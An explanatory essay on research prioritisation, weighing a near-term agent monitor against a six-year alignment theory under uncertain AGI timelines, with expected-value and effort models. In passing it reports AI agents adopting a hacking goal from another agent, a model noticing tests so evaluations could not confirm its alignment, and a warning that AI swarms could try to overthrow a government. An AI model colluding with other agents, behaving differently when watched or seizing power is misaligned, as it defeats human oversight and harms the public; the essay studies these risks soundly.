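# Whether to commit scarce effort to an uncertain research bet when AGI may come soon

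## What the decision is and how early research can be wasted

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and to keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. Some of its problems may take years to solve, if anyone can solve them, and AI that matches human experts could arrive before the slower projects finish. Researchers, team leaders and funders therefore have to decide whether to make a research bet, which means committing scarce effort to a line of research whose chance of producing a usable result is unknown and may be low.

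Suppose a funder can pay for six person-years of skilled labour, and two applicants each want all of it. The first leads a team of six who would spend one year improving a monitor that flags AI coding agents when they overstep their instructions. The gain would be modest, but it is likely because companies already run such agents and the team has built similar tools. The second applicant is a mathematician who would spend six years alone on a theory of when a learning system keeps the goals it started with. She will probably fail, but if she succeeds, the theory could bear on every advanced system built afterwards. Hiring five more mathematicians would not shorten her project to one year, because each step depends on the one before, a property called serial depth. The two projects use the same labour but finish five years apart, so if companies build the decisive systems in year four, the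 theory will come too late for them.

### The basic terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common conception, "Task Reliability", in which an AI is aligned if it does what we want, so aligning it means making it better at carrying out tasks. A funder who holds this view will see the monitor as relevant and the theory as a detour, while one who worries about the goals underneath good behaviour may see the reverse. Disagreements that seem to be about timing are therefore partly about what needs aligning.

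Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and definitions still vary. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", while the Singapore Consensus requires only that AI do most cognitive work as well as humans. The choice of definition can greatly change forecasts. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" were 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy institute RAND that was mostly drafted by language models under the researchers' direction.

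Transformative AI is AI with very large effects on the world, originally compared to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the threshold roughly where AI could take over from humanity if misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. He chooses that point because plans that produce results after it are likely to be badly disrupted.

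Each piece of research has a deadline, after which it can no longer affect how people build or govern transformative AI. This deadline can differ from the date AGI arrives. If developers settle a system's design a year before it becomes AGI, a theory about design has to reach them before they settle it, but they could still add a monitor later. The deadline has to be compared with the project's payoff time, which runs from the start of the project until someone uses the result and so includes the time adoption takes.

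An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, and timelines are "short" when much of the probability lies within about five years. People often reduce the distribution to one year, which loses most of the information. Ord gives the example of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who considers 2028 the most likely year but gives only a 27% chance that AGI will arrive by then.

Expected value accounts for such uncertainty by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Ord applies this to writing another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of coming sooner, so the project keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. This assumes that the book is worthless if transformative AI comes first. A funder can use the same method to compare a likely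 small gain with an unlikely large one, although it doesn't supply the probabilities.

She also needs to know the marginal value of effort, meaning what the next person-year adds, because the average value of all the person-years so far can mislead. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) models a problem of unknown difficulty by assuming that the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of *x*, the total effort that will go into it before anyone needs the answer. The marginal value of effort is then proportional to 1/*x*, so an extra person-year raises the chance of success ten times as much for a problem that will get 10 person-years in all as for one that will get 100. Cotton-Barratt calls his models crude, but it still seems true that a field with an excellent record can be a poor place for the next researcher.

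A project's counterfactual value is the difference it makes compared with what others, or later AI systems, would have done without it. If another team would have built the same monitor three months later, funding the project only makes the monitor available three months sooner.

### Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, decisions and reasoning are in idealised agents, meant to support alignment in the long run. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, sets out an agenda for it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that announced the agenda in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The topics include how an agent should model the world, choose between actions and handle uncertainty about logical and mathematical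 claims, and how a self-improving agent can reason reliably about its successors. MIRI thought it prudent to begin early because the technical challenges looked formidable, though it granted that smarter-than-human systems might be many decades away and that little was certain about their design. Very basic questions remain open almost twelve years later. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in an AI system. It compares two candidate frameworks, one that treats an agent as a maximiser of expected utility and one that treats it as a predictor that minimises "free energy", roughly the mismatch between its model and what it observes. The need for such definitions is no longer hypothetical, since in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI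 models, and that goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. The lack of agreed definitions after all this time is a reason not to budget for quick results, though it doesn't prove that the field is a dead end.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical parameters until the network's outputs are good, but nobody writes the procedure the network ends up following or can simply read it off the parameters. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that seem to represent a concept or step, suppress or alter them, and check whether the behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. This work appeals to safety researchers because behavioural tests can mislead. The Singapore Consensus reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being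 tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. A good enough account of the model's internals might show whether it would behave as well outside the test. Some of this work produces a tool within months, while fully explaining a frontier model would be a long-term bet. Because the work starts from existing networks, its main risk is that companies will change how they build them. Agent foundations avoids that dependence but may not describe any real system.

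### Five ways to lose the effort

Research is premature when people do it before they know enough, or have good enough tools, to do it well. This is only one of the ways research can be wasted, and the table applies five of them to the mathematician's theory.

| What goes wrong | How it could happen to the six-year theory | Question that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| The work finishes too late | Developers settle the design of the decisive systems in year four | Will it finish in time? |
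| The work fails | Six years yield partial results and no usable theorem | How likely is success? |
| It solves a problem that the actual systems do not have | The proof covers agents with one fixed goal, and the real systems have nothing of the kind | Will the results still be usable? |
| Nobody adopts it | The theory is right, but applying it costs developers more than they will pay | Will the results still be usable? |
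| Someone else, or a later AI, would have done it anyway | In year five an AI system could redo the whole project in a week | Is it better to wait, or to leave the work to AI researchers? |

Ord's July 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, describes several ways early research can be wasted. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord groups these under "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. He faults her for leaving herself exposed to bad luck when she could have worked on something else first, not for failing to foresee the future.

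The losses multiply. Let *V* be the worth of the result if developers use it and nobody else would have produced it. Then the expected direct value of a project is roughly

*V* × *t* × *s* × *r* × *a* × *c*

where *t* is the chance of finishing before the deadline, *s* the chance of success, *r* the chance that the real systems have the problem, *a* the chance of adoption, and *c* the share of the value that would not have come about anyway. Each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. As an illustration with invented numbers, five factors of 0.9 leave 59% of *V*, and five factors of 0.7 leave 17%. A project can look decent on every single count and still be worth a small fraction of its promise. The factors also pull against each other: two more years of work raise *s* and lower *t*.

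The same test applies to the monitor, but its weak points are different. It will very likely be ready in time, but companies that sell coding agents have their own reasons to build monitors, so *c* may be low. A new generation of agents could also make the tool obsolete within a year or two.

The formula is limited because it counts only direct value. Ord acknowledges that early research on a specific problem can also show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable among academics, and help raise money and recruit people. A failed project may have done some of that. But he insists that in that case these side effects are the reason for doing the work early, and a funder who relies on them should ask whether another project would produce more.

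### What ordinary research planning leaves out

Drug companies and space agencies also fund work that may fail, and they plan for that risk fairly well. They usually know when they need the result, or can at least tell when the deadline has passed. In alignment, nobody knows when results will be needed, and waiting to find out is a poor plan. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible.

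The deadline may also pass without clear warning. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to stay hard for years, and Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. People dispute what a threshold means while the systems are crossing it. Ord compares approaching AGI to hiking up into a cloud, where the haze thickens and no single step takes the hikers inside. He thinks it is already debatable whether current systems qualify as AGI. A new capability also probably exists first inside the company that developed it, so an outside researcher could spend a year working towards a deadline that has already passed.

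Missing a deadline does more harm when later work can't make up for it. Work that misses a product launch can go into the next version, but some steps in AI can't be reversed. Once a developer releases a model's parameters to the public, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, as the Singapore Consensus notes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which asks which challenges humanity can defer to aligned superintelligent AI, also singles out windows of opportunity that close early.

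Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any precautionary spending and take resources away from present problems for the sake of speculative scenarios. It also doesn't show which of the funder's two projects is better, because irreversibility raises the stakes of both. The funder has more reason to choose the monitor if an irreversible mistake is possible next year, and the mathematician if only a proper theory could prevent the mistake.

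### Who is deciding

A researcher has only one career and can't spread it over ten bets. Her choice depends heavily on her own skills and on the prospect of looking foolish. Cotton-Barratt remarked in 2015 that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely seem a waste afterwards. He thought this kept people from preparing for early AI, which then seemed improbable. Researchers whose colleagues now expect AGI within a few years may well feel the opposite pressure, against starting a theory that would take six years to develop.

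A team leader has a little more freedom, because she can give one member a long project while the others do work that will be useful sooner, as long as the team can spare that person and keep its funding. A team inside an AI company can also use its own results, which removes much of the risk that nobody adopts them.

Funders can back many projects at once, and those projects can fail for different reasons. Cotton-Barratt suggests a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at early and late AI. Ord wants funders to consider the community's overall mix of work, so that the value of one more grant depends on what others already support. However, a funder usually knows less about any single project than the person proposing it. Even with identical forecasts, a funder and a researcher may reasonably choose differently. For example, the mathematician may be right to pursue her theory because she has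 no other option half as good, while a funder with a better applicant is right to turn her down.

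## Estimating whether the work will be finished in time

The chance of finishing before the deadline probably changed more during 2026 than any other factor in the formula above. To estimate it, a funder has to decide which event counts as the deadline, find a probability distribution over its date, and compare that with how long the project will take to produce useful results.

### Choosing the deadline

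People who give dates for "AGI" often have different events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the moment AI takes over AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change how things turn out. Which of these sets a project's deadline depends on who would use the result and how.

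Some results have to be ready in time to be used in training a model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026 and then moved the start to January. A new pretraining method that appears in February will be too late for that model, even though nobody will have seen the model yet. If that model turned out to be the decisive one, the deadline for the method would have passed months before anyone knew.

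Other results have to reach human researchers while they still direct the field. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. A theory meant to guide human designers should reach them before then, unless AI researchers would use it themselves.

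Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. The summary of his August 2026 interview with Wiblin describes this as the deadline for alignment. This threshold suits work that people can add to a finished system, such as the funder's monitor for coding agents.

These dates could be close together or years apart. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, was still forecasting an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead also estimated the time from that milestone to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. He capped some of his simulations at two, five or ten years and made a quarter of them last at least six months, to allow for bottlenecks his model might leave out. He thought a gap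 of more than five years was quite unlikely once AI also speeds up the making of hardware. A gap of two or three years would still be enough to determine whether the mathematician finishes her theory. Mowshowitz expects a shorter gap, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher could use it to build better AI quickly.

It is safest to choose the deadline before looking at any forecasts. Otherwise, a funder who likes the mathematician's proposal can talk herself into using the takeover threshold as the deadline, even though the theory has to reach designers before their last human-led training run.

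### What forecasters currently expect

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives transformative AI a median date of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, leaving a 10% chance that it arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it arrives later. He kept the 2038 median in August, though he told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out it arriving in nine months.

Ord compares this with Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution at the time, which has a similar shape but is more compressed. It peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary of both distributions, although it understates how much information they contain.

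Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expect much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and he now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his dates deserve slightly less weight.

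| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (March 2026), in Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo (March 2026), in Ord | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ege Erdil, in Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
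| Halstead (August 2026), in AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Six forecasters (November 2026), in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| The same six, in Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis (2026), in Tom's Guide | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

The milestones differ, so the gap between 2027 and 2038 overstates the disagreement. An AI that can automate AI research may not yet be able to take over the world. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Still, most of the gap seems to come from real disagreement about the speed of progress.

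Larger groups of forecasters have also moved towards earlier dates while remaining very uncertain. Ord reports that within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced combined 80% intervals ranging from years to centuries, but those surveys are too old to be much of a guide to 2027.

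The November shift at AI Futures came mainly from a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%. Most of the group's simple extrapolations of the trend put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

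This agreement is weaker than it looks, because many of the methods start from Anthropic's recent progress or from what its own staff report. Outsiders also can't check much of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

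Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts such as the AI 2027 scenario and extrapolations of METR's well-known chart fail when AI is used for ordinary work. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast predicted. He points out that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

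That is a serious objection to reading dates off benchmark charts. It weakens the November forecast less, because Naam uses little or no Anthropic data and METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so they could both be right. The fastest company also matters more than the average one for a deadline, since only one developer has to reach the threshold.

### Comparing the deadline with the payoff time

Ord's book keeps 80% of its value because, on his distribution, there is an 80% chance that transformative AI takes longer than the five years the book needs to have an effect. Those five years cover planning the book, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and another year or more for readers to act on it. Ord used to think there wasn't enough time left for that. He had the same worry before writing *The Precipice*, which came out in time to influence many people who now work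 on existential risk. One success doesn't show that the next book would also come out in time, but the calculation shows that "it may come too late" can be a weaker objection than it feels.

Kokotajlo's March distribution gives a different answer. Ord splits it by US presidential term: a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. Five years from March 2026 is March 2031, which falls between Kokotajlo's median year of 2030 and January 2033, when the cumulative chance of arrival reaches 63%. The chance of arrival by March 2031 is therefore between 50% and 63%, so the book keeps between 37% and 50% of its value. Drawing a straight line between the known points gives about 46%.

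Whether these percentages justify a project depends on the next best use of the same effort. To match an alternative that is certain to finish in time, a five-year project has to be 1.25 times as valuable if its chance of finishing in time is 80%, and about 2.2 times as valuable if the chance is 46%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because best options are often several times better than the runners-up. He has no data for this guess, and the share would be lower on Kokotajlo's distribution.

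The length of a research project is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that it takes five years, a 30% chance of seven and a 20% chance of ten. The funder should work out the chance of finishing in time for each length, then average the results, weighting each by the probability of that length. The table does this for both March distributions, again using linear interpolation between the points that Ord reports.

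| Time from March 2026 until the result is in use | Share of value left, Ord's distribution | Share of value left, Kokotajlo's distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 46% |
| 7 years | 71% | 36% |
| 10 years | 59% | 27% |
| Uncertain: 5, 7 or 10 years | 73% | 39% |

The possible overrun lowers both columns by about seven percentage points, but this is 9% of the value on Ord's distribution and 15% on Kokotajlo's. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore worry more about optimistic schedules. The mathematician's theory would take six years, so if developers needed another year to apply it, the seven-year row would be the one to use.

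The calculation treats the project's length and AGI's arrival date as independent, which may be too pessimistic. If AI improves quickly, it may also speed up the research, so the project could take less time in the cases where less time is available. The size of this effect depends on how well AI can do the kind of research involved.

The November forecasts make even short projects look risky. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If a project has to pay off before such AI arrives, one that starts in December 2026 and pays off at the end of 2027 keeps only 35–65% of its expected value. In March, Kokotajlo gave such AI about a 10% chance of arriving within a year, so a one-year project would have kept about 90%.

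These figures are too pessimistic for the monitor. They are based on a project having no value until it is finished, which is roughly true of a proof but not of a tool. If the team releases a rough version in month three and companies use it, it does some good even if the deadline arrives in month eight. A funder who worries about the November forecast can ask the team for early usable versions, but the mathematician may have nothing comparable to offer.

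### Whether expert disagreement calls for a broad distribution

So far the answer has depended heavily on whose distribution the funder uses. Ord thinks she should respond to lasting expert disagreement by holding a broad distribution rather than picking one expert's. With a narrow distribution, she would have to think it very unlikely that some equally informed people see things more clearly than she does, although he says this happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. Most of them hold broad distributions themselves. He suggests that one could do a lot worse than mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil.

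The record of 2026 mostly supports him. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group was somewhat more confident, partly because three ways of estimating that date gave similar answers. By November its members were explaining why their model had been wrong about the speed of progress. Mowshowitz reports that Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. If careful full-time forecasters can change their estimates that much in three months, a funder who follows their work in spare hours shouldn't be confident about a particular year.

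But forecasters should update on new evidence, so a distribution that was broad in March can narrow by December. Ord's argument depends on there being too little evidence to pin down the date, and Lifland and colleagues think important evidence has since arrived. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of their update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Because much of the evidence remains secret and Naam's workplace data conflict with the faster forecasts, a broad distribution still seems right to methodical outsiders, though with more probability on the next two years than it had in March.

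Disagreement among forecasters is also a poor guide if the funder only counts how many hold each view. The latest short forecasts are not independent, because many of the people who revised their views in November were reacting to the same METR report. Several opinions based on one partly redacted document should count for less than several separate investigations. Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from differing definitions, and combining forecasts for different milestones will give a wider range than anyone's actual uncertainty about one of them.

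The main limit of Ord's claim is that a funder can't work out a project's chance of finishing in time just from knowing that the distribution should be broad. Ord's distribution and Kokotajlo's are both broad, but a five-year project has an 80% chance of finishing in time under Ord's and 46% under Kokotajlo's. Deferring to others also doesn't always lengthen timelines. When one commenter on Ord's essay did so, their distribution became a bit wider and its median later, but their probability of very short timelines also rose.

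Mixing the distributions does at least give her a usable floor. Suppose she gives equal weight to Ord's distribution and to one in which the deadline is 85% likely to arrive within five years, an invented figure for someone who shares the November view. Her five-year project keeps

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 15% = 47.5%

of its value, and 40 of those points come from the chance that Ord is right. Even if the second forecaster were certain that the project would come too late, she would still keep 40%. With only a one-fifth weight on Ord's distribution she would keep at least 16%. For a long project, it therefore matters much more how seriously she takes the longer timelines than whether the short ones say 2027 or 2029.

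### Whether a slowdown would move the deadline

People could choose to postpone the deadline, which the discussion so far has treated as outside the funder's control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues that they should. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, though he expected that progress would still seem fast. The deadline depends on what developers and societies do, and in November Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk does too, rejecting the picture of AI risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

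The slowdowns companies have made are short. La Nación reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no safety incident had forced it to. The company also introduced a trial 14-day waiting period during which a newly trained model may not do research on making its successor more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring such a wait to last 60 to 90 days. If the decisive system were three model generations away, three waits of that length would delay it by at most six to nine months. The actual delay would be shorter because human researchers could keep working during the waits.

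Even if every developer stopped for six weeks, a five-year project's chance of finishing in time would rise by less than one percentage point on either March distribution. A longer industry-wide delay would matter much more, especially to someone with short timelines. With a one-year delay, the project would keep about 85% of its value instead of 80% on Ord's distribution, and about 55% instead of 46% on Kokotajlo's. With a two-year delay, it would keep roughly 90% on Ord's and 70% on Kokotajlo's.

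It is hard to say how likely such a delay is. One company can't cause it alone, because its rivals may reach the threshold first. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI before anyone else. Critics such as the US representative Greg Casar think his plan is too weak and want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A common speed limit would also need an agreed way to measure speed. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's proposal to track its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In early December 2026 there were still only proposals and voluntary steps, and OpenAI had already released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

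A funder who does expect a slowdown has to be careful not to count it twice or leave it out. The AI Futures forecasts describe what happens if nobody slows down much, so she has to add her own estimate. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a one-year project has a 50% chance of being too late without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and that she gives a substantial slowdown a 30% chance. The overall chance of being too late is then

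0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15% = 39.5%

instead of 50%.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks developers should probably slow down now. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and even succeed. But his main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. These positions are consistent if the theory is valuable enough in cases where the world gets more time.

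## Estimating the chance that the research succeeds

A project that would finish in time can still fail. The funder can judge the monitor partly by the team's record, because the team has built similar tools and she can ask how many worked. The mathematician has no such record, since nobody has yet produced a theory of when a learning system keeps its goals. Her guess at how much effort the theory needs could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

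### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt estimates the chance of success by assuming that a problem is solved completely once total effort reaches some threshold, and that any less effort achieves nothing. A funder who is unsure even of the threshold's order of magnitude can treat it as equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between the lowest and highest plausible values. A threshold between 10 and 100 person-years is then as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. A realistic distribution would be a smooth hump, but in his example the flat one is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of 2 over the central range.

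Let *M* be the most effort the problem could plausibly need, and suppose researchers have already spent *R*₁ without success. The threshold must then lie between *R*₁ and *M*. On a logarithmic scale, that stretch has length ln(*M*/*R*₁). Raising total effort from *R*₁ to *R*₂ covers a length of ln(*R*₂/*R*₁). Every part of the stretch is equally likely to contain the threshold, so the chance that the extra effort succeeds is the fraction it covers:

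ln(*R*₂/*R*₁) / ln(*M*/*R*₁)

The formula follows from Cotton-Barratt's, though he doesn't write it in this form. He gives the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* as ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*), where *x* and *y* are the bottom and top of the box. After a failure, he cuts off the part of the box below the effort already spent and rescales the rest, so *R*₁ replaces *x*. For a very small addition to *R*₁, the new formula gives a chance of 1/(*R*₁ × ln(*M*/*R*₁)) per unit of effort, which matches his equation for the marginal chance.

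Suppose an agenda has absorbed 6 person-years and might need up to 6,000. Six more person-years would double the total, so the chance of success is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%. If researchers had already spent 600 person-years on an agenda with the same maximum, six more would give ln(606/600) / ln(6,000/600), or about 0.4%. The same six person-years are about 23 times as likely to solve the younger agenda's problem. Doubling the effort on the older agenda would give a 30% chance of success but take another 600 person-years.

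Treating the difficulty as known can greatly change the estimate. If the mathematician had already spent six person-years on her problem and were sure that it needed exactly 12, she would conclude that six more were certain to solve it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that such false certainty greatly overstates the value of extra work, and mentions open questions in AI alignment as a possible case. False certainty can also understate that value. Someone who is sure that the problem needs 1,000 person-years will see no point in six more, although the formula gives those six a 10% chance of solving it.

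### Why young agendas look attractive

A young agenda does well in this model because doubling a small total takes little effort, and because people haven't yet tried and failed enough to rule out an easy solution. The size of this advantage depends on the numbers the funder puts in, although the maximum matters less than one might expect.

| Most effort the problem could need | Chance that going from 6 to 12 person-years succeeds | Chance that going from 600 to 606 succeeds |
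|---|---|---|
| 1,000 person-years | 13.5% | 1.9% |
| 6,000 | 10% | 0.43% |
| 60,000 | 7.5% | 0.22% |
| 6,000,000 | 5% | 0.11% |

Raising the maximum from 6,000 person-years to 6 million only halves the young agenda's chance. Cotton-Barratt found the same insensitivity when he estimated the value of nuclear fusion research. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount spent so far. The expected benefit was then $22 per dollar. If reaching a 50% chance took 10,000 times the amount spent so far, the expected benefit would still be about $11 per dollar. The maximum matters more when researchers are already close to it, as the first row shows for the older agenda.

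Estimating how much effort people have already spent is harder, and it can change the answer far more. The mathematician could count only her own six years of preparation and claim a 10% chance. But if other researchers had spent 200 person-years on the same problem under different names, six more person-years would give her only about a 0.9% chance. Many "new" agendas are partly old ones, so a funder should ask what earlier work would have solved the problem if it had been easy.

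The formula is also unreliable when almost nobody has started. After one month of work, it would give six more person-years a 38% chance of producing a theory that might need 6,000, which is absurd. It assumes that the next piece of work could solve the problem. If the theory needs at least 10 person-years, going from 6 to 12 person-years has about a 3% chance of success, and if it needs at least 12, the chance is essentially zero. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of sending people to other stars, which is so far from possible that such an estimate would be badly wrong.

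The problem may also have no solution. Cotton-Barratt told a reader of the original post that his model assumes success is possible, and that the value of the work should be multiplied by the probability that it is. If the young agenda's problem is 50% likely to be solvable, the agenda's chance of success falls from 10% to 5%.

Failed work also lowers the probability that a problem is soluble. Suppose a problem looked 50% likely to be soluble when researchers had spent 6 person-years on it, and they have now spent 600. If it is soluble, they had a two-thirds chance of solving it by now. Their failure cuts the soluble share of the original probability from 50 percentage points to about 17, while the insoluble share stays at 50, so the problem is now only 25% likely to be soluble. Six more person-years therefore have about a 0.1% chance of solving it, instead of 0.4%. This correction makes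 older agendas look even worse, but a young agenda may deserve a low probability from the start if nobody has checked that its central question makes sense. The young agenda would lose its whole advantage if it were 23 times less likely to be soluble than the older one.

### Fields with many problems

The mathematician has one large problem, but mechanistic interpretability has many separate ones, and researchers can benefit from solving only some of them. Cotton-Barratt argues that the total benefit from such a field also tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources people put in, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 600 to 1,200 person-years would add about as much benefit as going from 6 to 12.

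The return on extra research effort falls as total effort grows because problems vary greatly in difficulty. If a field has about as many problems needing 1 to 10 person-years as needing 10 to 100, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average, the second group takes about ten times as much work to yield a similar benefit. This pattern can appear even if researchers don't choose their problems perfectly. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which researchers worked on all the unsolved ones at once. After 1,000 units of effort, the return on an extra unit was about a quarter of what it had been after 200, close to the one-fifth expected under logarithmic returns.

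Six person-years added to 600 in such a field would produce about 1.4% of the benefit of a doubling. The funder can be fairly confident of getting roughly this small benefit, whereas the mathematician, with a 10% chance of success, will most likely get nothing. The approximation is least accurate near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. This last exception is serious for alignment. If the only result that matters is a complete explanation of a frontier model, many smaller successes in interpretability may be little help in estimating the chance of getting it, and the funder should go back to the model for a single problem.

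### Work that more staff cannot hurry

Both models count person-years regardless of whether people can work them at the same time. Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's agent foundations agenda, uses a toy model to show why this matters. In it, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years.

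With 184 people, 180 can do the parallel work while the other four each take one of the long pieces. After five years they will have done 920 of the 1,000 person-years, but the long pieces will take another 20 years. Hiring 10,000 more people wouldn't help, because the long pieces are already running side by side and each one's years of work must be done in order. The programme would be only one-fifth of the way through the long pieces, which determine when it ends, but a funder who measured progress by effort would think it was 92% complete.

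Soares used the model to argue against speeding up AI in exchange for more alignment research. The programme just fits if AGI is 26 years away, but it fails if AGI arrives two years earlier, even if researchers have done all 900 years of parallel work. He thinks observing how existing systems behave is easier to divide among many people, while developing the right concepts is more serial. He doubts anyone could have produced general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry without years of concentrated thought. He also thinks a field may have to train a new generation on a flawed framework before someone sees past it.

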